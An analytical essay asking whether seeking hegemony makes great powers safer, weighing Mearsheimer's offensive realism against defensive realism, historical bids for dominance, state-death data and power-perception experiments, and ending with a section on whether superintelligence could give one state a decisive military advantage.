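At best, a great power can normally hope to dominate its own region and keep other states from dominating theirs. In *Can China Rise Peacefully?*, published in The National Interest, Mearsheimer explains the second aim. Great powers that share a region have to worry about each other, so they are less able to interfere elsewhere than a regional hegemon is. The United States, secure at home, keeps forces in Europe and East Asia, and Mearsheimer expects that a China without rivals in Asia would be free to do the same in the Western Hemisphere. He and Joshua Byun are writing a book on that danger, which they previewed in a talk (Mearsheimer and Byun 2026).

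Snyder doubts that water limits conquest as much as Mearsheimer claims. Japan successfully invaded the Asian mainland, which Mearsheimer attributes to the weakness of Russia and China. But if so, strong opponents rather than water may be what stops armies, or some states that didn't invade overseas may have had little interest in expanding.

Using the theory to support premise 3 raises a more awkward problem. By Mearsheimer's account, the United States is the only regional hegemon in modern history, and it still has a rival to fear. Regional hegemony makes the danger smaller and more distant but doesn't remove it. He could fairly reply that this is a great improvement, and he does call the United States the most secure great power in world history. But regional hegemony won't satisfy a state that insists on being impossible to dominate.

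The theory also gives a hegemon reasons to leave others alone. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States was the only great power, and it tried to spread liberal democracy and build an open world economy under its leadership. Mearsheimer calls this policy liberal hegemony. He argues that a state can pursue it only when it has no rival great power to worry about (Mearsheimer, 2019). He thought the same condition made the policy pointless, because a state with no serious rival gains little safety by remaking other countries. He told the Athens audience that his advice for those years would have been "Just maintain the status quo. You're the unipole." Instead the United States fought for twenty years in Afghanistan and invaded Iraq. It also helped China grow rich, which Mearsheimer had opposed from the start because wealth can become military power.

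Mearsheimer draws a similar limit in the 2025 article, where he asks how much power is enough. Rome destroyed Carthage and killed or enslaved most of its people. He calls such a policy morally depraved and strategically unnecessary, because a state is safe once it is much more powerful than the others. A defeated rival may even be useful, as Germany and Japan were against the Soviet Union. So the argument from survival, as its best-known defender makes it, supports being stronger than every other state but gives no reason to destroy or reform them.

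### Enough power, then stop

Kenneth Waltz's *Theory of International Politics* (1979), the founding text of this style of realism, also begins with anarchy and states that want to survive. Waltz concludes that states care more about keeping their place among the powers than about gaining as much power as they can, a view called defensive realism. A sensible government acquires what he calls an appropriate amount of power and then turns to other things, because others will combine against a state that goes on accumulating it. Waltz adds that if states wanted as much power as possible, they would join the stronger side and share its gains, but they usually join the weaker side.

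Nuclear weapons strengthen Waltz's case. Craig (2025) explains in *The normative problem of nuclear war* that Waltz thought a nuclear arsenal easily makes a state secure, since attacking it would be suicidal. If he was right, a state whose arsenal can survive a first strike can be safe without dominating others. Mearsheimer agrees that war between such states is especially unlikely, but he thinks they might still fight a conventional war or use a few nuclear weapons to gain bargaining advantage.

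Snyder is puzzled that Waltz and Mearsheimer disagree so much when their premises are so similar. He thinks Waltz would find little fault with any of Mearsheimer's five assumptions, and he traces the disagreement to Mearsheimer's unstated assumption that great powers place a very high value on security. Mearsheimer's states seek as much security as they can get, while Waltz's seek only enough.

Snyder also notices that Mearsheimer's world has little room for the security dilemma, although Mearsheimer quotes Herz's description of it to summarise his own theory. Herz was writing about states that want only safety. In Mearsheimer's theory, every great power short of hegemony is looking for a chance to expand, so they are right to fear each other. Expansion also takes something from its victims, unlike an arms programme. A state that conquers its neighbours for safety may look exactly like one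 that conquers them for gain.

Mearsheimer mainly objects that defensive realism doesn't fit the historical record. Napoleon, Bismarck and Hitler all started wars against other great powers, and Waltz has to treat these wars as the errors of reckless leaders. In Athens Mearsheimer went further and said that defensive realists end up with a merely normative theory, about how states ought to behave. That may be a fair criticism of a theory meant to explain history, but it doesn't support premise 3, which is about what would make a state safe, since many states may have sought dominance in the mistaken belief that it was safer.

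### Being a hegemon and becoming one

Nobody in this dispute denies that a hegemon is safe. The political scientist Jonathan Kirshner objects that this doesn't make a *bid* for hegemony safe, and Slenzok makes this his first criticism. A bid alarms other states, which arm and form coalitions, and most of the bids that Mearsheimer discusses ended in disaster for the bidder. A great power is by definition already hard to conquer, so a bid risks a fairly secure position for a more secure one.

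Whether a bid for dominance is prudent depends mostly on how safe the state would be without one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a successful bid would make a great power perfectly safe, while a failed one would leave it with a 30% chance of keeping its independence over the next few decades. If the bid succeeds with probability *q*, the state's overall chance of staying independent is *q* + 0.3(1 − *q*). If its chance without a bid is 95%, bidding makes it safer only if *q* is above about 93%. If its chance without a bid is just 50%, bidding makes it safer once *q* is above about 29%. A state with secure borders and a nuclear deterrent should therefore need a very high chance of success to justify a bid.

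Mearsheimer replies that Germany and others took a calculated risk and came close to succeeding, and that the coalitions against them formed slowly because each threatened state hoped another would do the fighting. He also argues that great powers expand only when they would gain more than they lose, and otherwise wait for a "more propitious moment". This answers the charge that his states are irrational, but it somewhat weakens the theory. On this version, states should bid for hegemony only when they will probably succeed, which for most great powers at most times means not bidding. Snyder adds that if a peaceful state always counts as biding its time, no peaceful state could be evidence against the theory.

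A better reply might be that the 95% isn't fixed, because it falls if a rival makes a bid for dominance, as one may if the state makes none. But the state can oppose a rival's bid without making its own. Mearsheimer recommends this to the United States, which he wants to contain China through an alliance in Asia. Britain did something similar for more than a century. It joined coalitions against whichever power threatened to dominate Europe, without trying to dominate Europe itself. Mearsheimer can explain Britain's restraint by the English Channel. Still, Britain stayed independent, which suggests that for some states, in some positions, blocking other states' hegemony is enough.

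### Assuming the worst

Mearsheimer concludes that because intentions are uncertain, states "must make worst-case assumptions about their rivals' intentions". Slenzok replies that uncertain things aren't unknowable. Investors are never sure what customers will want, yet many make money, and Canadians know well enough that the United States won't invade soon. The political scientist Shiping Tang calls the worst-case rule a sixth assumption, because it doesn't follow from Mearsheimer's other five.

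Slenzok also sees a conflict with assumption 5. Mearsheimer's rational states consider other states' preferences and likely responses. If they can do this, preferences are partly knowable, and a peaceful state has some chance of showing that it is peaceful, as in Kydd's reassurance game. If they can't, it's unclear how they could think strategically at all. Mearsheimer's own commentary relies on reading intentions. In 2014 he argued that Russia had no ambition to conquer Ukraine and blamed the crisis there on the West's expansion of NATO.

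His strongest answer is that no one can be sure of a rival's future intentions. He once asked Zbigniew Brzezinski, a former US national security adviser, what China's intentions would be in twenty or thirty years, and pointed out that Brzezinski couldn't even say who would be in charge. Evidence about today's leaders is poor evidence about their successors, who will inherit any power a rival gains now. This seems right, and it is a good reason to hesitate before helping a possible rival grow.

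Mearsheimer's second answer doesn't require anyone to believe the worst. His 2025 article argues that people worry about political violence even when it is improbable, because the consequences are so horrible. Three of the scholars who replied in Goddard, MacDonald and colleagues (2026), *Correspondence*, think this proves less than he wants. They argue that because he concedes great-power war is unlikely, the influence of its "shadow" must vary with circumstances. They also warn that leaders who obsess over an improbable war may neglect the economic and diplomatic tools that could help prevent it. Mearsheimer answered that such a war doesn't have to be likely for policymakers to pay it a great deal of attention.

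He is right about attention, I think most readers would grant, but attention is cheap and a bid for hegemony isn't.

If a government assumes the worst about its rivals, it should also assume they will respond to its bid for dominance in the worst way, by forming a coalition that destroys it.

Capabilities are also harder to judge than the contrast with intentions suggests. Mearsheimer counts Russia as a great power again from about 2017. Rajesh Rajagopalan, who also replied to the article, points out that Russia's economy was only about 7% the size of the American economy in 2024, a smaller share than in 1991. Mearsheimer answers that a great power is a state that could put up a serious fight in an all-out conventional war against the strongest state and has a nuclear deterrent able to survive an attack. The two agree on most of the numbers but disagree about how worried other states should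 be about Russia.

*The Iron Cage of International Anarchy* (Mearsheimer, 2026) follows great-power competition from 1800 to the present. According to India's World's summary, Mearsheimer finds such competition in every period, whichever states were the great powers, and concludes that "States in anarchy have no choice but to compete". The record suggests that great powers seldom trust one another for long. It is weaker evidence that they need hegemony, because for more than four decades of the Cold War, neither superpower dominated the other and the two never fought each other directly.

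### What survival is worth

A small chance of disaster outweighs everything else only if the disaster is extremely bad. Snyder suggests thinking of security as the probability that nobody will violate a state's core interests over some period. Extra power raises that probability, but it costs money and makes enemies. On the usual economic assumption, each addition is worth less than the one before, so a state should stop seeking more power at some point well short of hegemony. Mearsheimer writes as if the opposite were true. He expects a state with a marked advantage to become more aggressive because it has more opportunity.

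Slenzok argues that Mearsheimer can reach his conclusion only by giving security an absolute value. People need good health for nearly everything else in life, yet they don't spend all they have on it. A middling power such as Turkey is much safer than a small state that depends entirely on its allies, and its leaders may sensibly prefer schools or hospitals to a little more safety. Some of Slenzok's other arguments draw on Austrian and public-choice economics, which he admits are contestable, but this one doesn't rely on such controversial premises.

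Mearsheimer replies that a state can't prosper if it doesn't survive, so survival takes priority when the two conflict. That is hard to deny if survival means not being destroyed, but the 2025 article rejects this meaning as too narrow. Under its definition, a state survives only if it keeps all its territory and population and runs its own policy at home and abroad. A state that loses a province has therefore not survived, even though it can still be rich and free. Mearsheimer's reason for ranking survival first applies to the narrow meaning, but his theory needs the broad one to explain why great powers compete so hard. He defends the broad meaning by saying that it reflects how states think and act, but this again describes their behaviour without showing that it is wise.

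He could limit his argument to the worst cases. Permanent subjection is different from losing a province, because a people that suffers it may never get a chance to reverse it. It seems reasonable to sacrifice a great deal to avoid that. But the more a state values its independence, the worse a failed bid for hegemony becomes, by as much as a successful one becomes better. In the example above, the 93% threshold stays the same however much the state values its independence, because both options put the same thing at risk. A state that cares only about survival has no reason to gamble on hegemony unless the gamble improves its odds of surviving.

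### The status of Mearsheimer's "should"

Mearsheimer presents offensive realism mainly as a description of how great powers behave, but he adds that states should follow it "because it outlines the best way to survive in a dangerous world". This is advice on how to survive. It does not justify seeking domination, just as telling a burglar that the back door is safer does not justify the burglary.

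Mearsheimer agrees. He is the leading defender of something like premise 3, but he denies that premise 4 follows from it. In the 2025 article he rejects the view that, because leaders have a moral duty to protect their people, whatever they must do for the state's survival is moral. He argues that this view would justify almost any security measure, including the deliberate murder of huge numbers of civilians. He thinks that moral and strategic considerations sometimes conflict, that strategy nearly always wins when they do, and that it is better to admit this than to call the result just.

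Karkour (2026), in *Public intellectual and the prison of theory*, complains that Mearsheimer's theory offers very little beyond this. It supplies two moral-sounding limits, against hubristic wars and against exterminating rivals, and both rest largely on what survival requires. It doesn't help a government decide whether to stop a genocide in a country of no strategic importance, or how much risk of nuclear war it may impose on everyone else for the sake of its own position. Mearsheimer does think the United States should have intervened in the Rwandan genocide in 1994, but he doesn't get this from his theory. Karkour observes that on both Ukraine and China, Mearsheimer ends by hoping that leaders will avoid the worst.

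Karkour also suspects that talk of survival can disguise an interest in remaining dominant. Mearsheimer calls containing China a defensive strategy. Kirshner asks whether the survival of the United States really depends on keeping China from dominating Asia, and whether China's survival depends on dominating it. If neither does, each government is protecting its rank and presenting this as a matter of survival.

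Mearsheimer's theory doesn't excuse states for seeking domination, though he often writes that they have "little choice" or "no choice". The states he describes compare costs and benefits, let others do the fighting when they can, and sometimes wait decades for a good moment to expand. Since they can wait for the right moment, they can also decide against expanding.

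## Have states that sought or won dominance become safer?

Mearsheimer finds five great powers that have tried for regional hegemony, and Slenzok counts four failures among them.

| Bidder | Opponents that its own moves brought in | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| France under Napoleon | Russia, his ally until he invaded it in 1812; then Prussia and Austria, as his army fell apart | Allied armies entered Paris in 1814 and 1815 and restored the monarchy |
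| Germany under Wilhelm II | Britain, after the invasion of Belgium; the United States, after submarine attacks on its ships | Defeat in 1918, loss of about a tenth of the population, strict limits on the army |
| Germany under Hitler | The Soviet Union, which he invaded in June 1941; the United States, on which he declared war that December | Unconditional surrender, occupation by four powers, division until 1990 |
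| Japan | The United States, whose fleet it attacked in December 1941 | Two atomic bombs, surrender, occupation until 1952 |
| United States | No great power | Hegemony in the Western Hemisphere by about 1900 |

### How the coalitions formed

The coalitions formed late and hesitantly. Prussia stayed neutral in 1805 while Napoleon beat the Austrians and Russians at Austerlitz, and a year later it lost most of its own army before Russian help could reach it. Austria and Prussia sent troops into Russia with Napoleon in 1812. Stalin signed a pact with Hitler in 1939 and was still shipping him raw materials when the German invasion began. This fits Mearsheimer's point that threatened states hope somebody else will do the fighting. A state seeking dominance at any of these moments might reasonably have thought that the coalition would never form.

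The opposing coalition usually formed because the state seeking dominance went on to fight another great power. Napoleon invaded Russia largely because it would no longer help him cut off British trade. Germany's leaders let their submarines attack neutral ships in 1917 because they hoped to starve Britain before American troops could make a difference. Hitler told his generals in 1940 that defeating Russia would take away Britain's last hope. Japan attacked the American fleet so that it could seize oilfields in South-East Asia, after the United States and others had cut off its oil in response to its earlier conquests. In each case, the state took on a new great power to escape trouble that its pursuit of dominance had already caused, which fits Alcibiades' claim that Athens could not fix the point at which its empire would stop.

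Britain fought in all four coalitions and the United States in three. Mearsheimer calls them "offshore balancers" because both intervened from across the water. In a review of *Tragedy*, Sempa (2002) agrees with him that who ruled an undemocratic great power made little difference to other states, and that a Europe dominated by the Kaiser's Germany would have been as dangerous to them as one dominated by Hitler's. If that is right, a state that seeks dominance only for safety can expect to face much the same coalition as one that seeks it for plunder.

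The United States met nothing like this when it expanded in North America. It bought Louisiana from France in 1803, took about half of Mexico's territory in the 1840s and drove Native American nations off their land, and nobody nearby was strong enough to stop it. Britain held Canada but had rivals in Europe to worry about, and by 1900 it had decided to get along with the Americans. Slenzok attributes the American success to the exceptional weakness of the regional competition. The American case is therefore a poor guide for states surrounded by other great powers, which have the most reason to fear domination and generally the least chance of winning hegemony.

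### What the failed bidders would have suffered otherwise

Nobody can observe what would have happened to the four losers if they had held back. German leaders in 1914 expected Russia to finish a large rearmament programme by about 1917. If they were right that Russia could then have dictated to them, a gamble with poor odds might still have been their best option. Japan's leaders had watched European empires take over most of Asia and had seen foreign powers exploit China's weakness. This argument is much harder to make for Hitler, since Britain and France went to great lengths in the 1930s to avoid fighting him.

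In three of the five bids for dominance, the state kept its independence. The United States also kept its territory, while France and Wilhelm's Germany lost some of theirs. Hitler's Germany and Japan lost their independence for years. Five cases, two of them German, can't really support a percentage, but if 60% were the true odds, a bid would make a state safer only if its chance of staying independent without one was below 60%. If survival includes keeping one's territory, as Mearsheimer thinks it should, only one bidder in five survived, although the chance of keeping all territory without a bid would also be lower.

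After 1945 West Germany and Japan gave up seeking hegemony, grew rich and did not have to fight for their independence again. This does not prove that they had never needed hegemony, because they lived quietly under American protection, much like the people Pericles said needed "vigorous protectors", and nuclear weapons had changed the risks of attacking anyone.

### States that died

The best evidence on the other side is the number of states taken over by others. The political scientist Tanisha Fazal (2022), in *The Return of Conquest?*, defines state death as a state's formal loss of control over its foreign policy to another state. From 1816 to 1945, a state disappeared from the map every three years on average, when the world had about a third as many states as it has now. About a quarter of all states in that period died violently. Austria, Prussia and Russia had already divided Poland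 between 1772 and 1795, and it stayed off the map for more than a century. Paraguay lost a war against Argentina and Brazil in 1870, and Japan annexed Korea early in the twentieth century. *Tanisha Fazal* (2014), an E-International Relations interview, quotes her as saying that nearly half the states of 1816 no longer exist.

These figures are evidence that fear of subjection is not mere paranoia. But if a quarter of states died violently, three-quarters did not, which is still better than the bidders' 60% above, and those three-quarters include many states far weaker than Germany or Japan. Fazal also finds that about half of the states that died violently since 1816 later came back, often because their people had kept resisting, so perhaps one state in eight was permanently eliminated by force.

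*State Death in the International System* (Fazal 2004), a statistical study of when states die, found that the relationship between power and survival was "tenuous" and that location mattered more. Buffer states, which lie between two rivals, were significantly more likely to die than others. Each rival fears that the other will take the buffer and gain strength from it, and neither can credibly promise to leave it alone. Even if both rivals would prefer an independent buffer and the buffer threatens nobody, this security dilemma can lead one of them to take it.

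Douglas Lemke has since repeated the test on newer data that include rebel governments and unrecognised states such as Somaliland. His chapter *Political Geography and the Survival of States* (2025) finds strong support for the claim about buffer states, and none for the suspicion that territorial disputes explain both why a state is a buffer and why it dies. Buffer states also lose more wars, so power does matter once fighting starts. In a short review of Lemke's book, Gleditsch says the findings fit the idea of an international society with rules better than they fit realism.

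After 1945, conquest of whole states almost stopped, and few of the states that survived dominated anyone. Fazal credits a norm against taking territory by force, along with nuclear weapons, the balance between the superpowers, and trade, which gave countries access to each other's resources without an invasion. Princeton University Press's summary of Fazal's book *State Death* emphasises that the United States backed the norm. Weak states could therefore be safe without ruling their neighbours, but partly because the United States found it useful to keep borders where they were, a policy it could change.

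The norm against conquest now looks like a weaker protection. In 2014 Fazal described Ukraine as something like a buffer between NATO and Russia, and said she didn't expect the norm to last for ever. In 2022 Russia tried to take the whole country, and *Conquests Are Back* (Fazal 2025) describes the norm as crumbling. That gives states near Russia a reason to want better armies and firmer allies, but it's hard to see how it gives them a reason to want to rule Russia, because being able to defeat an invasion would solve the problem.

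### The American nuclear monopoly, 1945–49

Mearsheimer thinks a state could achieve global hegemony only if it could devastate its rivals without fear of retaliation. The United States came closer to that position than any state before it during the four years when it was the only country with atomic bombs.

Some people wanted the United States to use its atomic monopoly before it ended. Leslie Groves, the general who had run the project to build the bomb, wrote in early 1946 that a ruthlessly realistic United States would destroy any unfriendly country's ability to make atomic weapons before it became a threat. The philosopher Bertrand Russell argued that while only the West had atomic weapons, it should make the Soviet Union accept international control of them, under threat of war if necessary. Calls for preventive war became more public after the first Soviet test in August 1949. Francis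 Matthews, the secretary of the navy, proposed in an August 1950 speech that the country should be willing to start a war to compel cooperation for peace. President Truman's administration disowned the speech, and Truman told the country that preventive war was "the weapon of dictators". The air force also suspended the head of its war college for remarks similar to Matthews's.

NSC 68, a secret policy review that Truman's officials finished in April 1950, advised against deliberately starting a war with the Soviet Union, for both moral and military reasons. It noted that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant. It also estimated that atomic bombing alone would not make the Soviet government surrender, and that Soviet armies could still overrun most of Europe and Asia. In the middle of 1948, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, but it had only about fifty,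 and its monopoly didn't give it a decisive strategic advantage.

Nobody could have attacked American cities during the US nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949, but hardly anybody could have attacked them without it either. The monopoly may have discouraged a Soviet attack on Western Europe, if Stalin ever wanted to make one. It didn't stop him from helping communists to power across Eastern Europe or from blockading West Berlin. It also gave him a strong reason to build his own bomb quickly. The Soviet Union had a small bomb project during the war, and within weeks of Hiroshima Stalin had turned it into a crash programme.

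The preventive-war debate also shows what happened when a state held back, which the cases of Napoleon and the others cannot. The United States had a large but temporary lead and did not use it to start a war. The Soviet Union got the bomb, later built an arsenal to match the American one, and never came to dominate the United States. This is evidence against the view that only a war could prevent disaster, though it would be stronger evidence if the Cold War had been calm. Advocates of preventive war could fairly point to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the two countries came close to a nuclear war that would have been far worse than any war in 1948.

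### The United States after 1991

If dominance makes a state feel secure, the United States ought to have fought less once it was the only great power.

More than a quarter of US military interventions between 1776 and 2019 took place after the Cold War, according to the political scientist Caleb Pomeroy's *The Damocles Delusion*, which uses a dataset compiled by Sidita Kushi and Monica Duffy Toft. The post-Cold War years are only about 12% of that period, so interventions came roughly two and a half times as often as before. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the change, since the United States was a minor power for its first century and couldn't have intervened in many places. A comparison with the Cold War alone would be fairer.

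An intervention doesn't show that the intervener felt unsafe. International relations scholars often say that strong states intervene because they can, and Mearsheimer's account of liberal hegemony is one version of this argument. But fear certainly drove some interventions. After al-Qaeda killed nearly 3,000 people on 11 September 2001, the United States invaded Afghanistan, and in 2003 it invaded Iraq over weapons that turned out not to exist. Fazal counts both occupations as violent state deaths. Osama bin Laden had listed the presence of American troops in Saudi Arabia among his grievances in the 1990s, so American primacy had helped create an enemy that the United States couldn't deter.

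No other state came close to threatening American independence in these years, which is most of what offensive realists mean by safety. Dominance worked by that measure, but it did much less to make Americans feel safe.

### Does power make people feel safer?

Robert Jervis had noticed that "increased power brings with it new fears", and Pomeroy set out to test the idea. The proposed psychological explanation is that people who feel powerful don't need to pay close attention to others, so they rely more on gut feeling, stereotypes and what they already believe, which tends to make other people look more hostile.

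In July 2021 Pomeroy asked 880 adults in Beijing to imagine leading a country whose neighbour would have its first nuclear bomb within six months. Everybody read that there was a 10% chance the neighbour would eventually use such weapons against them. Some read that their country was much more powerful and that an attack on the nuclear sites would have a 90% chance of success. The rest read that the two countries were similar in power and that an attack would have a 10% chance. On a scale from 0 to 10, the people leading the powerful country rated the threat about 0.25 points higher than the rest did, and their support for an attack about 0.26 points higher. The effects were larger among people who already thought other countries had aggressive intentions towards China.

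A longer version, with 1,434 American adults in May 2024, added a third group who led a much weaker country with a 5% chance of a successful attack. People in the powerful country agreed more than this group that the neighbour probably had aggressive intentions (by 0.24 on a seven-point scale) and that other countries would follow it in building bombs (by 0.15). They also supported an attack more (by 1.21 on a ten-point scale), thought the situation more urgent and were more confident in their own judgment.

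The effects on perceived threat are small, but they run opposite to what most theorists would predict. The large effect on support for an attack is weaker evidence, because Pomeroy changed two things at once, one of them the attack's chance of success. People don't need intuition to prefer an attack with a 90% chance of success to one with a 5% chance. The odds could also explain the answers that Pomeroy treats as signs of intuitive thinking, such as agreeing that risky action now would be better than losses later. Pomeroy's analysis attributes 77% of the rise in support for an attack to intuitive thinking, but some of that may be sensible thinking about the odds. People could also have reasoned that a weak country that builds a bomb next to a much stronger one is probably building it with that neighbour in mind.

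Pomeroy looked for the same pattern among real officials, using a 2020 survey of 245 members of the Russian elite, including people from the government, the security services, the media and business. Those who thought Russia had grown stronger and more influential under Putin saw more threats. A one-point rise on Pomeroy's index of perceived Russian power was associated with roughly double the odds of calling the United States a threat, and with a rise of 0.18 on each of two five-point scales, one for the danger of NATO expansion and one for Ukraine's hostility. Pomeroy controlled for membership of Putin's party, but people who believe the Kremlin about Russia's recovery may also believe it about Russia's enemies without being party members, so power may not have caused the fear.

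A sense of American power went along with a sense of threat in the Cold War documents, which cover 1945 to 1988 in 300 volumes and about 142 million words. Pomeroy used a statistical model that places words close together when they appear in similar contexts, and words for American strength were closer to words for a hostile rival than words for American weakness were. In a typical passage, from a 1970 National Security Council meeting, President Nixon calls the United States the strongest nation in the world, and his deputy defence secretary worries at length about Soviet missiles. But officials at such a meeting would probably discuss both subjects whether or not feeling powerful made them feel threatened.

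Other researchers have found different results. In an experiment by David Rousseau and Rocio Garcia-Retamero (2007), which Pomeroy cites, people who learned that their side was stronger saw less military threat. Michael Tomz and Jessica Weeks (2013) found that the military balance had no effect on support for attacking. Dustin Tingley (2017) got mixed results on rising and declining power, in experiments with a different purpose. Pomeroy's studies are larger and more varied than any one of these, but the question is open. If Pomeroy is right, a government that seeks power until it feels safe may never stop, and it will keep using premise 1 to justify itself long after the danger has shrunk.

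### Defensive strikes in the laboratory

We can't tell what frightened people want to do to the other side from how threatened they feel. *War or Peace?* (2017) describes experiments in which students from the United States (115), China (106) and Japan (99) played a game against strangers from all three countries. Each player had thirty seconds in which they could press a red button. An American player, for example, got 14 dollars if neither player pressed it, 12 dollars for pressing it first, and nothing if the other player pressed it first. A player whose opponent pressed first couldn't retaliate.

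Chinese players struck Japanese players 20 percentage points more often than they struck each other, and Japanese players struck Chinese players 25 points more often than they struck other Japanese. American students treated everyone alike. If two players who both try to strike are equally likely to be first, a purely selfish player expects to gain by trying if they think the other is more than 25% likely to try. The groups' average estimates of that likelihood ranged from 34% to 62%, so fear was enough to make striking sensible, even for players who wished nobody harm.

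Players who had pressed the red button could then switch to a blue one, which cost both sides the same small amount and ruined nobody. In each country, more than half switched. Of all the Chinese players, only 15% stayed with the red button against a Japanese opponent, and of all the Japanese players, 24% did so against a Chinese one. When the researchers asked players to imagine a game in which the other person couldn't strike, most said they would be unlikely to press the button. Most of the players who struck, then, wanted safety and would accept it without ruining the other player. States don't often have an option like the blue button, though arms control and fortified borders sometimes come close.

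In a second experiment, 127 American adults watched one of two real CNN interviews about trade with China before playing. Those who saw the gloomier interview struck Chinese opponents 13 percentage points more often than Japanese opponents, while those who saw the more hopeful one treated the two almost alike. The difference between the groups fell just short of statistical significance. The samples are small, and the result about the blue button is the most fragile because it rests on the 33 Americans, 45 Chinese and 72 Japanese who had struck and understood the rules of the follow-up game.

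## Does advanced AI make the fear better founded?

Most states that sought hegemony lost to coalitions, and Mearsheimer thinks that oceans and rivals' nuclear weapons keep any state from dominating the whole world. Some writers on AI think that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work, could remove all three obstacles for the first state to get it. If they are right, a state that fears domination today has more to fear than Athens did, and getting superintelligence first would also bring more safety than hegemony ever has.

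### From a lead in AI to a decisive advantage

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls this view the dominance doctrine. It begins with AI that can do most AI research. Progress then no longer depends on the supply of talented people, and each generation of systems helps to build a better one. If chips or electricity run short, the systems may help to design faster chips and make more of them. A developer that reached this point slightly before its rivals would extend its lead, because its better systems would also improve faster. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose essay the paper quotes repeatedly, thinks a lead of a few months could be decisive, since by then it might separate roughly human-level AI from something far beyond it.

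The evaluation group METR tracks the length of tasks that AI can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Amadori and colleagues cite METR's early estimate that this length doubled about every seven months. In November 2026, METR put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. The doctrine predicts this kind of acceleration, although completing a long task is different from deciding what to research.

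AI that could do most kinds of work would also let a country produce and invent much faster than its rivals, and a state with a far larger economy and better technology can usually turn them into military strength. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* allows that such growth might shift the distribution of power even if no wonder weapon appeared. AI may also affect national power less visibly, by changing how well a state understands its situation and adapts to it. *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), includes this among AI's effects on national power.

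The weapons on the doctrine's list include huge, tightly coordinated drone swarms and cyberattacks that might stop a rival from retaliating at all. Missile defence could improve too. Aschenbrenner imagines robot factories building thousands of interceptors for every missile an enemy could fire. A state with such weapons could disarm its rivals with little harm to itself, then use threats or force to shut down every other AI programme so that nobody could catch up later.

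In *Offensive realism and the insecure structure of the international system* (2019), Maurizio Tinnirello applies offensive realism to AI and global hegemony, and thinks it very likely that states will use AI for war. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites this chapter for the idea that a decisive advantage could take the world "from anarchy to hierarchy". Oceans would offer less protection, because a cyberattack doesn't need a landing fleet and a large enough force of drones might not need many soldiers. A disarming strike or a missile shield would let a state devastate its rivals without fear of retaliation, which is the exception Mearsheimer allows. Premise 2 would then be false, because the rival would be an authority above other states.

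The remaining obstacle is coalitions, which take time to form. *Will there be an AI hegemon*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that would-be hegemons succeeded early on because they moved faster than their opponents could coordinate, and usually failed once they slowed down. A transition to superintelligence that took ten years would be much less likely to produce a hegemon than a faster one, so much of the doctrine depends on the transition being fast.

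### Would nuclear weapons still protect a rival?

In a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that nuclear weapons would still protect a state from a rival with a large economic lead from AI. In his view, nuclear weapons transformed war because they let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has about 7% of the American population and a minuscule economy, yet its weapons make it quite secure against invasion. The United States can't use its already enormous economic lead to remove North Korea's government, and Fearon thinks a larger lead from AI wouldn't change that.

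To undo this protection, AI would have to enable either a strike that destroys all of a rival's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence against them. A disarming strike would have to find and hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried weapons stores at about the same time. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse the whole operation, so Fearon doesn't see how even a superintelligence could work out its chance of success. The rival can also add decoys. A cyberattack might disable the rival's communications, but probably only temporarily, and the rival can isolate its control systems from outside networks.

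A missile shield has a different weakness, because nuclear weapons don't have to arrive by missile. Smugglers get large quantities of drugs across borders and might do the same with small bombs. Russia, worried about American missile defences, has developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can travel long distances on its own. Even if AI made submarines easy to find in the oceans, the United States could keep missile submarines in Lake Superior and Russia in Lake Baikal, where enemy ships can't hunt them.

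Fearon complains that some of this debate is "AGI Calvinball", after the comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go. If people can assume that AI will have any power physics allows, they can always invent a threat that nothing can counter. But if AI did have such powers, racing to build it would be a poor response too, because people couldn't safely trust even their own government with it.

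Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable, and that people who speculate about whether a superintelligence could defeat a nuclear deterrent might be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them. That is a good reason not to be very confident in any list of countermeasures. But the best part of Fearon's argument doesn't depend on knowing what superintelligence could do. A leader who orders a first strike has to risk losing several cities on a plan that has never been fully tested, and an AI's assurance that the plan will work can't be tested either.

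The rival can't run the test either, so the uncertainty that restrains one government will make the other fear that its weapons wouldn't survive. Fearon accepts that AI might make a first strike somewhat more likely to succeed against today's forces, but expects the threatened state to build new weapons and change its procedures in response. Some of those responses would be dangerous. For example, missiles programmed before launch to need no further orders would be safe from hacking but impossible to call back.

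Fearon's reassurance applies mainly to states with nuclear weapons. Most countries have none, and Fearon agrees that an early lead in AI could help an attacker against them, much as early use of drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. If several states had the technology, Fearon guesses that it would favour defenders, because attackers have to cross open ground and better targeting makes this deadlier. By Jervis's reasoning, that would ease the security dilemma, but only after the leader's rivals had caught up.

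### Could the leader keep its lead?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum object that people who want to race seem to assume that some level of AI gives power over everyone with weaker systems, including a rival one level behind. The necessary gap may be much larger. For example, a state at level 30 might dominate a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29. Domination would then depend on how far ahead the leader can get.

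Followers have some advantages. They can train their own systems on the outputs of the leader's system, which is called distillation, or steal the leader's model outright. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level security scale on which only the highest level can withstand the best-resourced state attackers. When they wrote in 2025, most estimates put AI companies at level 2 or 3, and they doubted that quick fixes could raise this much. A thief still needs the skill and computing power to use a stolen model, so theft would help a great power more than a small country.

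New ideas also take time to become weapons. Fearon points out that a brilliant design for a drone swarm still requires factories, production processes and thousands of small decisions by people who disagree with each other. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) lists more limits on the race, including the world's few advanced chip factories, the electricity supply, elite engineers who number only in the hundreds, and the difficulty of financing up to $9 trillion of investment in five years. Believers in the dominance doctrine answer that AI will help overcome such limits. They may be right, but AI has to be very good before it can do so, which gives rivals more time.

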